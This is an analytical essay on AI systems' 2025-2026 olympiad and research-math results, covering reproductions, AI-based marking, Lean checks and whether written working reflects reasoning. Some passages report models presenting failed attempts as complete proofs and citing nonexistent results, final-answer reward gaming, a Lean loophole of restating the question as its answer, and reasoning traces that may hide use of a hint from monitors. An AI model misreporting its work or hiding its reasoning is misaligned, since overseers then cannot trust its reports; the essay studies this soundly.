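Cline, which makes a coding tool, gave the same problems to eight models, including the three that had perfect scores in Das's runs. GPT-5.6 Sol again scored 42, Claude Fable 5 scored 41 and Kimi K3 scored 35. Kimi K3 lost three points on problem 2 and four on problem 6. The software around the model, the time it had, the marking and chance could all have contributed to the difference from Das's result.

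Cline's markers were also AI models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 marked each proof without knowing which model had written it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. The markers had a marking guide and reference solutions, some of them in Lean. The models being tested had only one tool, for submitting a solution, and their instructions prohibited internet use. Cline checked the logs for browsing and published the models' working.

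These are sensible precautions, but Cline also fixed faults in its software after the first round, tried every model several times and kept the best mark on each problem. Combining the best marks can produce a total that no single run achieved. Suppose one run scores 7, 4, 0, 7, 7 and 0 on the six problems, for 25 points, and another scores 7, 1, 3, 7, 7 and 2, for 27. Both miss gold. Taking the better mark on each problem gives 7, 4, 3, 7, 7 and 2, for a total of 30.

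Those two runs are invented, but the combined marks are the ones Cline reports for DeepSeek V4 Flash, the cheapest model in its test. Cline advertised the result as a gold medal for 12 cents, but that price covers only the model's single best run, which may have scored less than 30.

The marking matters just as much here, because DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro all scored 30, one point above the cutoff. Each had three complete solutions, worth 21 points, and 9 points of partial credit, so each needed at least 8 of those 9 points to reach 29. AI judges gave NVIDIA's 2026 entry about two points too many, and if the same error occurred here, all three models should have scored 28. Their gold-level scores are therefore much less secure than GPT-5.6 Sol's 42, which Cline says other groups have also reproduced with different software.

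The table brings the runs together. A dash means that the accounts cited here give no detail.

| Run | Score | Who marked it | Internet access | Public before the exam? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested by MathArena | About 13/42 | Human judges | — | Yes |
| IMO 2025: Huang and Yang's pipeline | Five of six problems | Huang and Yang | Off | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 yes, GPT-5 no |
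| IMO 2025: DeepSeekMath-V2 | Five of six problems | Reported by DeepSeek | — | No |
| IMO 2026: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, tested by Das | 42/42 each | — | — | — |
| IMO 2026: eight models, tested by Cline | 16 to 42 | AI models | Forbidden, with no browsing tool | — |

The last column matters for contamination. Cline says the problems are too new to be in the models' training data but gives no release dates to support this.

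A headline listed beside ITBear's *小红书大模型dots-note-3.0 IMO满分摘金* (2026) gives a clue to when Kimi K3 was released. It shows that on 22 July Moonshot AI was already answering accusations that it had trained Kimi K3 on another model's output. If the company released the model after the exam, it probably did so within a week, which makes accidental contamination unlikely.

### Is the released dots model the one that the IMO graded?

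Xiaohongshu's perfect score is official, so it would be especially useful if outsiders could run the system that earned it. According to Chen, the company said on 22 July that it would release dots-note-3.0 "in the near future". On 14 August it released dots3-note preview. Reports of the olympiad result and dots studio's *dots3-note-prev*, the official description of the release, both use "note" for the lightest model in the dots3 family, so it is easy to assume that dots-note-3.0 and dots3-note preview are the same model.

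Xiaohongshu used a separate branch of the model and its own harness for the olympiad, not the system it released. Van Weelie points out that news reports crediting the released model with 42 points overstate what the company released. The company has not said how the branch differs from the released model. It may have had only a little extra training, or a great deal of training on proofs.

*AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the software in more detail. The system drafted several proofs of each problem, then checked, revised and combined them in a repeatable cycle much like Huang and Yang's. It also used the programming language Python to help with the analysis.

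A Python program can do harmless calculations, but it can also download a web page if its computer is online. To repeat the run, an outsider would need to know the network settings as well as the list of tools.

An outsider could build a similar system from this description and the released model. The licence allows commercial use, and dots studio recommends running a compressed version on one machine with eight specialised chips. Such a machine is expensive for an individual but ordinary for a university laboratory. The outsider would still have to guess the prompts, the number of drafts and the rule for stopping. A technical report might have filled some of these gaps, but the company, which had promised one within a week of the release, had not published it by 17 August.

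字母榜 argues that the perfect score must reflect real ability because the IMO keeps its problems secret. That argument doesn't apply to a model released a month later, after Xiaohongshu had put its own proofs online.

If the released model scored 42 on the 2026 problems, the score could therefore reflect training on the solutions. A contest held after 14 August 2026 would be a much better test, but a low score there would not discredit the olympiad result, because the missing branch or software might explain it.

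### What a reproduction proves

If outsiders reproduce a score without a certain kind of help, they show that the score is possible without it. They can't show whether OpenAI or Google used that help, because a company can help a system that would have succeeded anyway. An engineer might add a hint to be safe, or to get a proof before the deadline.

How far a reproduction should reduce suspicion depends on how much it says about the original system. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this easier to see. If H means that the company gave hidden help and S means that its system got the announced score, the rule is:

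P(H given S) = P(H) × P(S given H) ÷ [P(H) × P(S given H) + P(not H) × P(S given not H)]

The probabilities in this example are invented. Before hearing the score, a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a company would give its system hidden help. The reader thinks the system would have an 80 per cent chance of reaching 35 points with help, but only a 20 per cent chance without it, because the best public model has just scored 13.

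The company then announces 35 points. The probability that it gave help and got this score is 0.10 × 0.80, or 0.08, and the probability that it gave no help and got this score is 0.90 × 0.20, or 0.18. The announcement should raise the reader's suspicion from 10 per cent to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 per cent, because the score seemed much less likely without help.

Next, outsiders solve the same problems with a public model released before the exam. The company's own model was probably at least as good, so the reader now thinks it had a 60 per cent chance of reaching 35 unaided. The probability of concealed aid falls to 0.08 ÷ 0.62, or about 13 per cent.

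Suppose instead that the only reproduction comes a year later, from a much stronger model. That is very weak evidence of what the older model could do, so the reader raises the 20 per cent only to 22 and remains almost as suspicious as before.

| What the reader knows | Chance of 35 points without help | Suspicion of hidden help |
|---|---|---|
| Only the announced score | 20% | 31% |
| A much stronger model got the same score a year later | 22% | 29% |
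| A public model from before the exam got the same score | 60% | 13% |
| The company's model would certainly have got 35 unaided | 100% | 8% |

In the last row, the reader is certain that the model could get the score without help, yet their suspicion falls only slightly below the 10 per cent they started with. Reproducing a score can remove the suspicion that it is too good to be true, but it does little to reduce a reader's general distrust of the company, except that a company with a capable model has less reason to cheat.

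Huang and Yang's runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 resemble the third row. They are probably better evidence about Google's entry than about OpenAI's, since Google used an advanced version of Gemini, while OpenAI's experimental model had no public counterpart. They also needed a pipeline, whereas OpenAI said it used no evaluation harness, so they don't show that OpenAI's method works. As evidence about the 2025 scores, the 2026 runs belong in the second row, because GPT-5.6 Sol's 42 points are almost no indication of what an unreleased OpenAI model could do a year earlier.

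The timing is much better for the perfect scores of 2026, but the models are less comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were among the strongest public models, whereas Xiaohongshu's released model is deliberately light. A 42 from a leading American model is therefore only modest evidence that a light model can get the same score.

DeepSeek V4 Flash is closer in size to dots3-note preview. It has 284 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion at a time, compared with 280 billion and 16 billion for dots3-note preview. It scored 30 points in Cline's test, 12 fewer than Xiaohongshu's 42. The gap is weak grounds for suspicion, since Cline's models did not have Xiaohongshu's checking software. Huang and Yang's pipeline made an even larger difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score.

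Size is also an imperfect guide to ability. Van Weelie reports company figures in which dots3-note preview scored 81 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72. About half the competitors' scores in the company's table have an unexplained asterisk, so the exact gap may not mean much.

Outsiders could test the remaining doubt by running DeepSeek V4 Flash through a similar cycle of proving, checking and revising, without internet access, on problems newer than the model. A score near 42 would make Xiaohongshu's result much less surprising. Huawei has described so little of Celia that outsiders can't tell which public model would be a fair comparison.

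The best reproduction would use the original system, which is possible for NVIDIA's officially graded 30 points because NVIDIA released its models and code. Repeating the whole run would cost about $14,400, assuming $3 per GPU-hour. The problems are now public, but the released models are fixed, so if they are the same versions used in the exam, they have had no new chance to train on the solutions.

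One rerun might miss 30 points by bad luck. If outsiders ran the system ten times and it reached 30 in six of them, they would have a rough measurement of its chance of succeeding without help, which the reader in the example had to guess. Xiaohongshu could make the same check possible by releasing the branch and the software it used.

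## Do the solutions show reasoning?

Even if outsiders reran NVIDIA's system offline and it scored 30 again, some people would deny that it had reasoned, because they define reasoning more strictly than others do.

### What people mean by "genuine reasoning"

On the least demanding definition, a system reasons if it produces valid arguments for problems that are new to it. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) in effect used this definition in *Proof or Bluff?*, where they had experts mark models' proofs for a contest that had just taken place and treated the marks as a measure of rigorous reasoning. Lawsen (2025) applies a similarly undemanding standard in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, counting a correct program as a sign of reasoning even if the model would make mistakes carrying out the program's steps one by one.

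Other researchers also want reliability. They expect a system that can solve a puzzle with five pieces to solve the same puzzle with ten, since the rules haven't changed. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, applies this standard. It also doesn't count answers that a model gets by running a program, and it appeals to the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a person who follows rules for Chinese symbols without understanding any Chinese.

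A third definition requires that the system reach its answer through the steps it shows. A pupil who copies the answer to 17 × 24 from a neighbour and then writes out a correct multiplication ending in 408 has given a valid argument but has not got the answer from it. People who want to supervise AI systems by reading their working, the subject of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), need the working to show how the system reached its answer, as do people who hope it will reveal a hidden hint.

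### A worked example from 2026

The first problem of the 2026 olympiad has a short solution, so it is easy to test each definition on it. *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2026) gives the full wording and a solution. In the problem (IMO, 2026), Confucius starts with 2026 whole numbers on a blackboard, all greater than 1 and not necessarily different. In each move, he chooses two numbers m and n, both greater than 1, from different places on the board. He replaces them with gcd(m, n), the largest number that divides both, and lcm(m, n)/gcd(m, n), where lcm(m, n) is the smallest number that both divide. He continues for as long as he can. Contestants had to prove that he always ends with exactly one number M greater than 1, and that M does not depend on his choices.

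If a board has only 12 and 18, their gcd is 6 and their lcm is 36, so the first move replaces them with 6 and 36/6, which is also 6. The next move turns 6 and 6 into 6 and 1, and the game ends with M = 6.

M is not always the gcd of the starting numbers, though a hasty solver might conclude that it is from this example, because 6 is also the gcd of 12 and 18. The numbers 4 and 8, whose gcd is 4, become 4 and 2, then 2 and 2, then 2 and 1, so M is 2.

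The proof that the game stops uses the number of prime factors of all the numbers on the board, including repeats, plus the number of entries greater than 1. For 12 and 18, this total is 8, because they have six prime factors (2, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 3) and both are greater than 1. The total drops to 6 after the first move and 3 after the second.

The total drops in every game because the two new numbers multiply to lcm(m, n), which is mn divided by the gcd. If the gcd is greater than 1, at least one prime factor disappears, and the number of entries above 1 can't rise because m and n were both already above 1. If the gcd is 1, the new numbers are 1 and mn, so the prime factors stay the same but there is one fewer entry above 1.

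The total is never negative, so it can't keep dropping by whole numbers, and the game must stop. It can stop only when fewer than two entries are above 1. At least one entry above 1 always remains, because every move leaves either a gcd above 1 or the number mn. Chen's own argument is slightly different: each move either adds a permanent 1 to the board or reduces the product of all the numbers.

For the second part, let p be a prime that occurs x times in m and y times in n, with x no larger than y. It then occurs x times in the gcd and y − x times in the other new number. Any whole number that divides both x and y also divides y − x, and any that divides both x and y − x also divides y. So gcd(x, y − x) = gcd(x, y), and the greatest common divisor of p's exponents across the board never changes.

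At the end, every entry except M is 1, so p has exponent 0 everywhere else and its exponent in M must equal this unchanging number. The same is true of every prime, so the starting board determines M. For 4 and 8, the exponents of 2 are 2 and 3, whose gcd is 1, so M = 2. Chen remarks that this is essentially Euclid's algorithm, which finds a gcd by repeated subtraction, applied to 2026 numbers.

### What a reader can infer from such a proof

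A reader can check every step of this proof in a few minutes and be certain that it is valid. If a model wrote the proof and the problem was new to the model, that is enough to meet the first definition.

It is not much evidence of strength, though. In Cline's test, all eight models got 7 out of 7 on this problem in their best attempts, and so did the median student. The weakest model, Qwen 3.6 35B A3B, got only 9 points on the other five problems combined.

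The proof also doesn't show where the idea came from. Euclid's algorithm is in many textbooks, and a model might recognise it at once or arrive at it after an hour of failed guesses. The same is true of human proofs. Chen explains that he does all the writing in his notes, but that the ideas are a mixture of his own, the organisers' and other people's. A reader with only the text of a solution could not tell which ideas were his.

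If an engineer had added "consider the exponents of each prime" to the prompt, which gives away most of the second part, the finished proof could be identical. We can learn more by altering the problem. If the second new number were lcm(m, n), without the division, 12 and 18 would become 6 and 36 and then never change, so a model that repeated the old proof would be wrong.

### Right answers without valid proofs

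In early 2025, AI models were much better at finding answers than at proving them. Leading models matched top students in contests that ask only for a number, such as the AIME. Petrov and colleagues then gave 11 models the six proof problems of the 2025 US olympiad. They tested most of the models within hours of the problems' release, and each model tried each problem four times. Two judges from a panel of four marked each solution. All four panel members had been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one.

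A version of DeepSeek-R1 that came out two months after the contest had the best average, 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3. Seven of the models averaged 2 points or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks.

The way the models failed worried the judges. Students usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models almost always presented their attempts as complete solutions, although OpenAI's o3 acknowledged failure twice. The models skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial", or checked a pattern in small cases and asserted that it held in all cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited results that do not exist.

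Training probably explains part of this. Developers commonly reward a model when a program can extract the right final answer from its text, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof. Petrov and colleagues saw a symptom of this in the models' tendency to box a final answer even when the problem didn't ask for one. On problem 5, the model QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfied the condition, but boxed only the number 2.

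Models also marked proofs poorly. When o3-mini marked its own solutions using a marking scheme and a correct solution, it gave them an average of 19.5 points, compared with 0.9 from the human judges.

These results are now out of date. By November 2025, Google's experts were giving the strongest systems between half and three quarters of the marks on the same US problems, and in 2026 the IMO gave two systems full marks on a new paper. Models also got better at judging proofs. INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, had experts assess more than 5,000 proofs that models had written for problems from 20 competitions. It found that models were approaching human experts at telling valid proofs from invalid ones.

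The gap has not closed entirely. In problem 3 of 2026, two players mark cuts on a stick and then take turns claiming pieces, and the task is to find how much of the stick the first player can guarantee. With one mark each, the answer is two thirds. The first player marks the stick a third of the way along, and the opponent's best reply is to halve the longer part. This leaves three equal pieces, and the first player gets two of them. For n marks each, the answer is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1).

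Someone can guess this formula from small cases and still fail to prove that the opponent can always hold the first player to it. Chen describes a common and plausible attempt, in which the opponent repeatedly takes the two longest pieces and either halves one or trims it to match the other. He gives a stick in five pieces for which every version of this plan fails. NVIDIA's system got one point out of seven on this problem.

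### Apple's puzzles and the replies

The best-known test of reliability came in June 2025. Shojaee and colleagues chose four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise in small steps, which contest problems don't allow. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

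The researchers analysed 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt for the Claude and DeepSeek models, and used a simulator to check every move. Where possible, they compared a reasoning model with a version that does not write long working first. The plain versions did as well or better on small puzzles and the reasoning models did better on medium ones, but beyond a certain size both kinds solved none. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less working, although they had plenty of tokens left.

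Two further results seem more damaging. The models did no better on the Tower of Hanoi when they were given the procedure and only had to follow it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also make around 100 correct moves with ten disks, yet it went wrong after about four moves of a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The researchers suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, the model's performance depended partly on how familiar the puzzle was.

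Lawsen, who credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied within days. The clearest objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), another response, states that a boat for k people is enough only if k is at least 4 or there are at most 2k − 1 pairs. A boat for three can take five pairs across but not six, and the Apple team had also set puzzles with six or more. A model that correctly called these puzzles impossible would have scored zero. The team has since dropped them, but points out that the models were already failing with three pairs, which is solvable.

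Lawsen also argued that the models were hitting length limits, or cutting their answers short to avoid them. One wrote that it was stopping to keep its answer from getting too long. But by Lawsen's own corrected estimate, a full list of moves fits into 64,000 tokens for up to 12 disks, and most models collapsed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255, which abbreviating the answer would not explain.

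A better defence is that a single wrong token can spoil a long list of moves. At Lawsen's rate of ten tokens per move, the solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.9999, independently of the others, it completes the list correctly 77 per cent of the time. At 0.999, it does so only 8 per cent of the time. A very small rate of slips could therefore look like a collapse in reasoning. Slips can't explain failures on the 11-move River Crossing puzzle, however, because even at 0.999 a model would complete a list of about 110 tokens correctly about 90 per cent of the time.

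Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Their success shows that they had the general method, but it is weak evidence of reasoning about anything new, because the program is a standard exercise and they may have memorized it.

The Apple study shows that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures, and sometimes at short ones, but not that they were unable to construct an argument. Many mathematicians could prove that a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi needs 1,023 moves and would still make a mistake if they had to write them all down. Every model in the study also predates the systems that scored 35 points in July 2025 and those of 2026.

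### What a Lean check certifies

A Lean check removes almost all doubt about whether a proof is valid, but it applies only to the formal statement, which people or programs have to translate from English. Suppose somebody translating the blackboard problem forgets that both chosen numbers must be greater than 1. Confucius could then choose 6 and 1, replace them with 1 and 6, and go on forever, so the first part of the problem would be false. Other mistakes make a problem too easy. Joseph Myers, in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, warns about the default values that Lean gives to operations that would otherwise be undefined. For example, dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers.

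Some proofs also rely on assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. For problems 3 and 4 of the 2025 olympiad, Harmonic's Lean solutions used native_decide, a command that runs a compiled program and trusts the result. In Meiburg's thread *Harmonic* (2025) on the Lean forum, Kim Morrison reported checking these uses by hand and finding them correct. Myers replied that a proof needing such a review is an informal solution, not a formally verified one. Harmonic's chief executive defended the command as powerful and rarely wrong, and said the company could turn it off with little loss. The proofs are very probably right, but confidence in those two depends partly on Morrison's manual check.

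Even a perfect check of a proof doesn't show how good its ideas are. Axiom (2026), the start-up behind AxiomProver, describes an argument that was obvious in ordinary language but took 2,054 lines of Lean, so a proof's length doesn't indicate its depth. Almost no student solved the hardest problem that AlphaProof solved in 2024, yet Epoch AI calls AlphaProof's solution "surprisingly uninteresting".

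Checking a proof by computer also doesn't show who or what wrote it, so a company could truthfully announce that a computer had verified every line of a proof that a person wrote.

### When the problem asks for an answer

Many olympiad problems ask the contestant to determine something and then prove it. Myers (2025) pointed out in *IMO 2025 problem statements* that this was true of all five problems outside geometry in 2025. In 2026 it was true of problems 3, 4 and 5. A Lean theorem has to state what it proves, so a person or a program must put the answer in the file before the proof can be complete.

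Myers distinguishes two ways of setting such a problem. In easy mode the file already contains the answer, while in standard mode the system must fill it in. Having the answer can make a problem much easier. In the 2025 tiling problem, the obvious arrangement gives 4,048, but the right answer is 2,112. A file that contains 2,112 rules out the obvious arrangement from the start, and discovering that it isn't the best was much of what made the problem hard.

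Standard mode also has a loophole, which is that a system can restate the question as its answer. Myers illustrates this with Fermat's last theorem, posed as the problem of finding every n for which some positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The real answer is 1 and 2, and proving it took mathematicians more than three centuries. But a system could fill the blank with "the set of all n for which such numbers exist". Lean would accept a one-word proof of this, because the two sides of the equation would be identical. There is no general rule Lean could use to recognize a proper answer, so a person has to check that the answer is a proper one.

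When Harmonic published the proofs for its 2025 result, Myers noticed that the files given to the prover seemed to include the answers. The chief executive explained that a separate system had proposed the answers and that the prover had received none of the reasoning behind them. He had no more to share about how that system worked. The two systems together solved the problems in standard mode if the separate system ran without human help, but the result was partly human work if a person picked among its suggestions. The Lean files would be the same either way, so they can't rule out this kind of concealed aid.

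A system can also find an answer by trial and error. It could propose ten values, try to prove each one correct, and keep the one whose proof Lean accepts. That involves no outside help, but a correct answer is then weaker evidence of insight than it would be in a student's script. The same question applies to HOA, the open-source system that proved all six problems of 2026 from another company's formal versions. On half the problems, its score is stronger evidence of insight if those versions left the answers blank.

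### Does the written working show how the model got there?

Outsiders can't read the reasoning traces of many systems, even though traces look like the obvious place to find out what a model did. Shojaee and colleagues used Claude and DeepSeek models for their closest analysis because they couldn't access the traces of OpenAI's o-series. Where traces are available, there are reasons both to take them seriously and to doubt them.

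The best reason to take the solutions seriously as evidence of reasoning is how language models work. A model computes each token in a fixed number of stages, so it can't complete a long chain of steps, each depending on the last, while computing a single token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that when a solution needs such a chain, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, which means at least part of the process appears in the text.

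The Apple experiments are consistent with this. On medium puzzles, models that wrote out long working did better than versions that didn't, even with the same token limit. The researchers also extracted every candidate solution from Claude's traces and checked it in the simulator. With five to seven disks, later candidates were somewhat more likely to be right than earlier ones, as expected if the model was using what it had already written.

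But the argument applies only to problems that a model can't solve without writing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A written solution to an easy olympiad problem may therefore reveal little about how the model solved it, because a strong model could know the solution before it starts to write.

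A model's written working can also mislead. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones, so much of its working contributed nothing to the answer. Shojaee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a model's working and its final answer did not match, and QwQ's box around the number 2 is a small example of this. A trace with no mention of a hint is poor evidence that the model had none, because the model might use a hint and write as if the idea had come from its own exploration.

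An experimenter can test whether a model relies on its written working by altering that working partway through. Suppose a model is halfway through the blackboard problem and has written that 4 and 8 lead to 2. The experimenter changes the 2 to a 4 and lets the model continue. If it then writes that M is always the gcd, it was relying on that line. If it corrects the error, the line at least influenced what it wrote next. If it writes the correct proof with no sign that the change affected it, it probably wasn't using the line. Anyone can run this test on an open-weight model, but outsiders would need a company's cooperation to run it on a private system.

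Without such a test, false starts are among the more informative parts of a trace. A model that guesses that M is the gcd, tries 4 and 8, and then abandons the guess is less likely to be reciting a stored solution than one that writes the invariant in its first line. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model trained on thousands of traces with false starts may have learned to write them even when it does not need them.

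## Does an olympiad gold medal show general intelligence?

General intelligence is the ability to do well at many different kinds of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. An olympiad medal is decent evidence of it in a person. Psychologists have known for more than a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a teenager who can solve five IMO problems will probably also learn a new job quickly.

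Inferring general intelligence from a gold medal depends on facts about people. The same memory, attention and schooling help a student with geometry, essays and travel plans, so one ability is a sign of the others. We also know a lot about the student before seeing any score, such as that she can hold a conversation and find her way to the exam hall. A machine may have one of these abilities without the rest. For example, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not play draughts.

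Language models are harder to judge than Deep Blue, because the same model can write letters, translate and program as well as prove theorems. People have to test how far a model's olympiad skill extends to other work.

### OpenAI's case for generality

The best argument for generality in July 2025 was Noam Brown's claim that OpenAI's system "isn't an IMO-specific model", which Willison quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Brown contrasted it with earlier systems for Go or poker, which took researchers years to develop and could do little else.

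Brown said the new techniques helped with tasks whose results are hard to check. A program can mark a short-answer contest like the AIME, but an IMO proof is pages long and takes experts hours to grade. If OpenAI had found a way to train a model on such work, the method might also help with legal analysis or experiment design, which have no answer key either.

Each company's model had a single submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap, in a form that no program could check. Epoch AI thought this was a real accomplishment, though it was otherwise unimpressed by the scores.

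Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, and Gary Marcus replied in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that neither company had explained why its system was so much better than earlier ones. They saw little reason to assume that unknown techniques would work on other kinds of problem. The objection was fair at the time, because outsiders could not test either system on any other kind of task.

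They also thought the muttering style of OpenAI's proofs suggested that the system was not a standard language model, which made them doubt that it had the usual breadth. This is weaker evidence. Epoch AI's author thought the style looked like unedited working, which a general model could also produce.

### How hard the five solved problems were

Epoch AI mainly argued that the 2025 IMO gave the systems almost no chance to show a new ability. It used the MOHS difficulty ratings of Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. Chen rated the five problems the systems solved 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the unsolved one 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower.

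AI systems had already solved harder problems. Google's Deep Think solved one rated 30 for difficulty in May 2025, and AlphaProof solved one rated 40 the year before. A score of 35 therefore showed an ability that was already known, and the failure on problem 6 ruled out only extremely fast progress.

Problem 3, the hardest of the five, illustrates what Epoch AI's author meant by a problem that can be solved by doing the obvious thing. It concerns functions f from positive whole numbers to positive whole numbers for which f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all a and b. Contestants had to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such function and every n.

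Because the condition holds for all a and b, a solver can try convenient values. Setting both to n shows that f(n) divides nⁿ. Trying primes then shows that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. In the second case, suppose an odd prime p divides f(n). Setting a = n and b = p shows that f(n), and therefore p, divides pⁿ − 1. But p divides pⁿ, so it can't divide pⁿ − 1. Hence f(n) is always a power of 2 in this case, and further work of the same kind gives c = 4. OpenAI's and Google's proofs both used this approach, as human solutions do.

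Problem 1, about sunny lines, was the easiest for people, but it gave the systems some trouble. Once a person sees that one line must run along a side of the triangle, it is obvious that removing it leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen's solution makes this step in one sentence, while both AI proofs used paragraphs of algebra, which an Epoch AI writer attributed to a lack of spatial intuition. If so, the systems achieved a gold-level score without an ability that almost every gold medallist has.

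Epoch AI's analysis covers only 2025 and relies on the ratings of one expert, though a well-respected one. The perfect scores in 2026 included full marks on two problems on which the median student scored zero.

### Is olympiad skill far from research?

Kevin Buzzard won an IMO gold medal before he went to Cambridge as an undergraduate. He later wrote that when he arrived, he was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". Emily Riehl quoted him in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* and added that a research problem can take nine years instead of nine hours. Riehl had asked chatbots about her field, category theory. They were usually right about standard topics, but every model she asked made the same subtle mistake about a newer topic.

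Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto whom Willison (2025) quotes, also noted that students have an average of an hour and a half per IMO problem, while good research takes months or years. He suspected that AI still lacked long-term planning and consistency, and that unclear rewards hampered training. He wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon, but that some of the obstacles might soon disappear.

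AI solved its first famous problem ten months later. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For example, four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that for large n, the number of pairs per point grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

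By July, work with Anthropic's model Fable had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps built from polynomials. One such map takes (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another polynomial map undoes it by subtracting y² from the first coordinate. The original map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches small areas, is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, any polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant can be undone by another polynomial map. The counterexample showed that this is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it.

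On 20 November 2026, sixteen months after Litt's remark, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, open since 1859, limits how far the number of primes below any given point can differ from a standard estimate. The announcement came during a rapid run of results in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

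Two of these three famous results are disproofs, but the larger counts don't support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

These results contradict the belief that research would long remain too lengthy and difficult for AI. Davis and Marcus had called it "pure fantasy" to expect AI to produce world-class mathematicians within a year, which now looks wrong. Riehl had said that she would trust an AI proof only if a proof assistant could check it. The Riemann proof, about 17 million lines of Lean, meets that condition, and the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

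Other parts of the sceptics' case still stand. Research includes deciding what to ask, and in 2026 the models mostly answered questions that people had already chosen. Tao (2026) pointed out that anyone can generate open problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but we would learn nothing from solving the vast majority of them. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, and say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can find them.

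Research is also supposed to leave people with a better understanding. Cutts (2026) reports in *AI is turning math into a science* that Alpöge had a 250,000-page written version of the Riemann proof, which he considered "slop" and did not publish. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight to count as one. That seems too strict, since a correct answer could then fail to be a proof merely because nobody had studied it yet.

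Some AI proofs do pass expert checking. In October, human experts worked through an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

### How much people contributed

Alpöge contributed a great deal to the Riemann proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, he describes starting in an easier setting and steering the work towards another setting that might let him combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, and Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

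Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, believes that current AI could not have solved the hypothesis alone. An earlier attempt gives this some support. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member simply asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related question, raising the known minimum share of the relevant zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. This attempt was in August, so the model may also have been weaker than the one Alpöge used.

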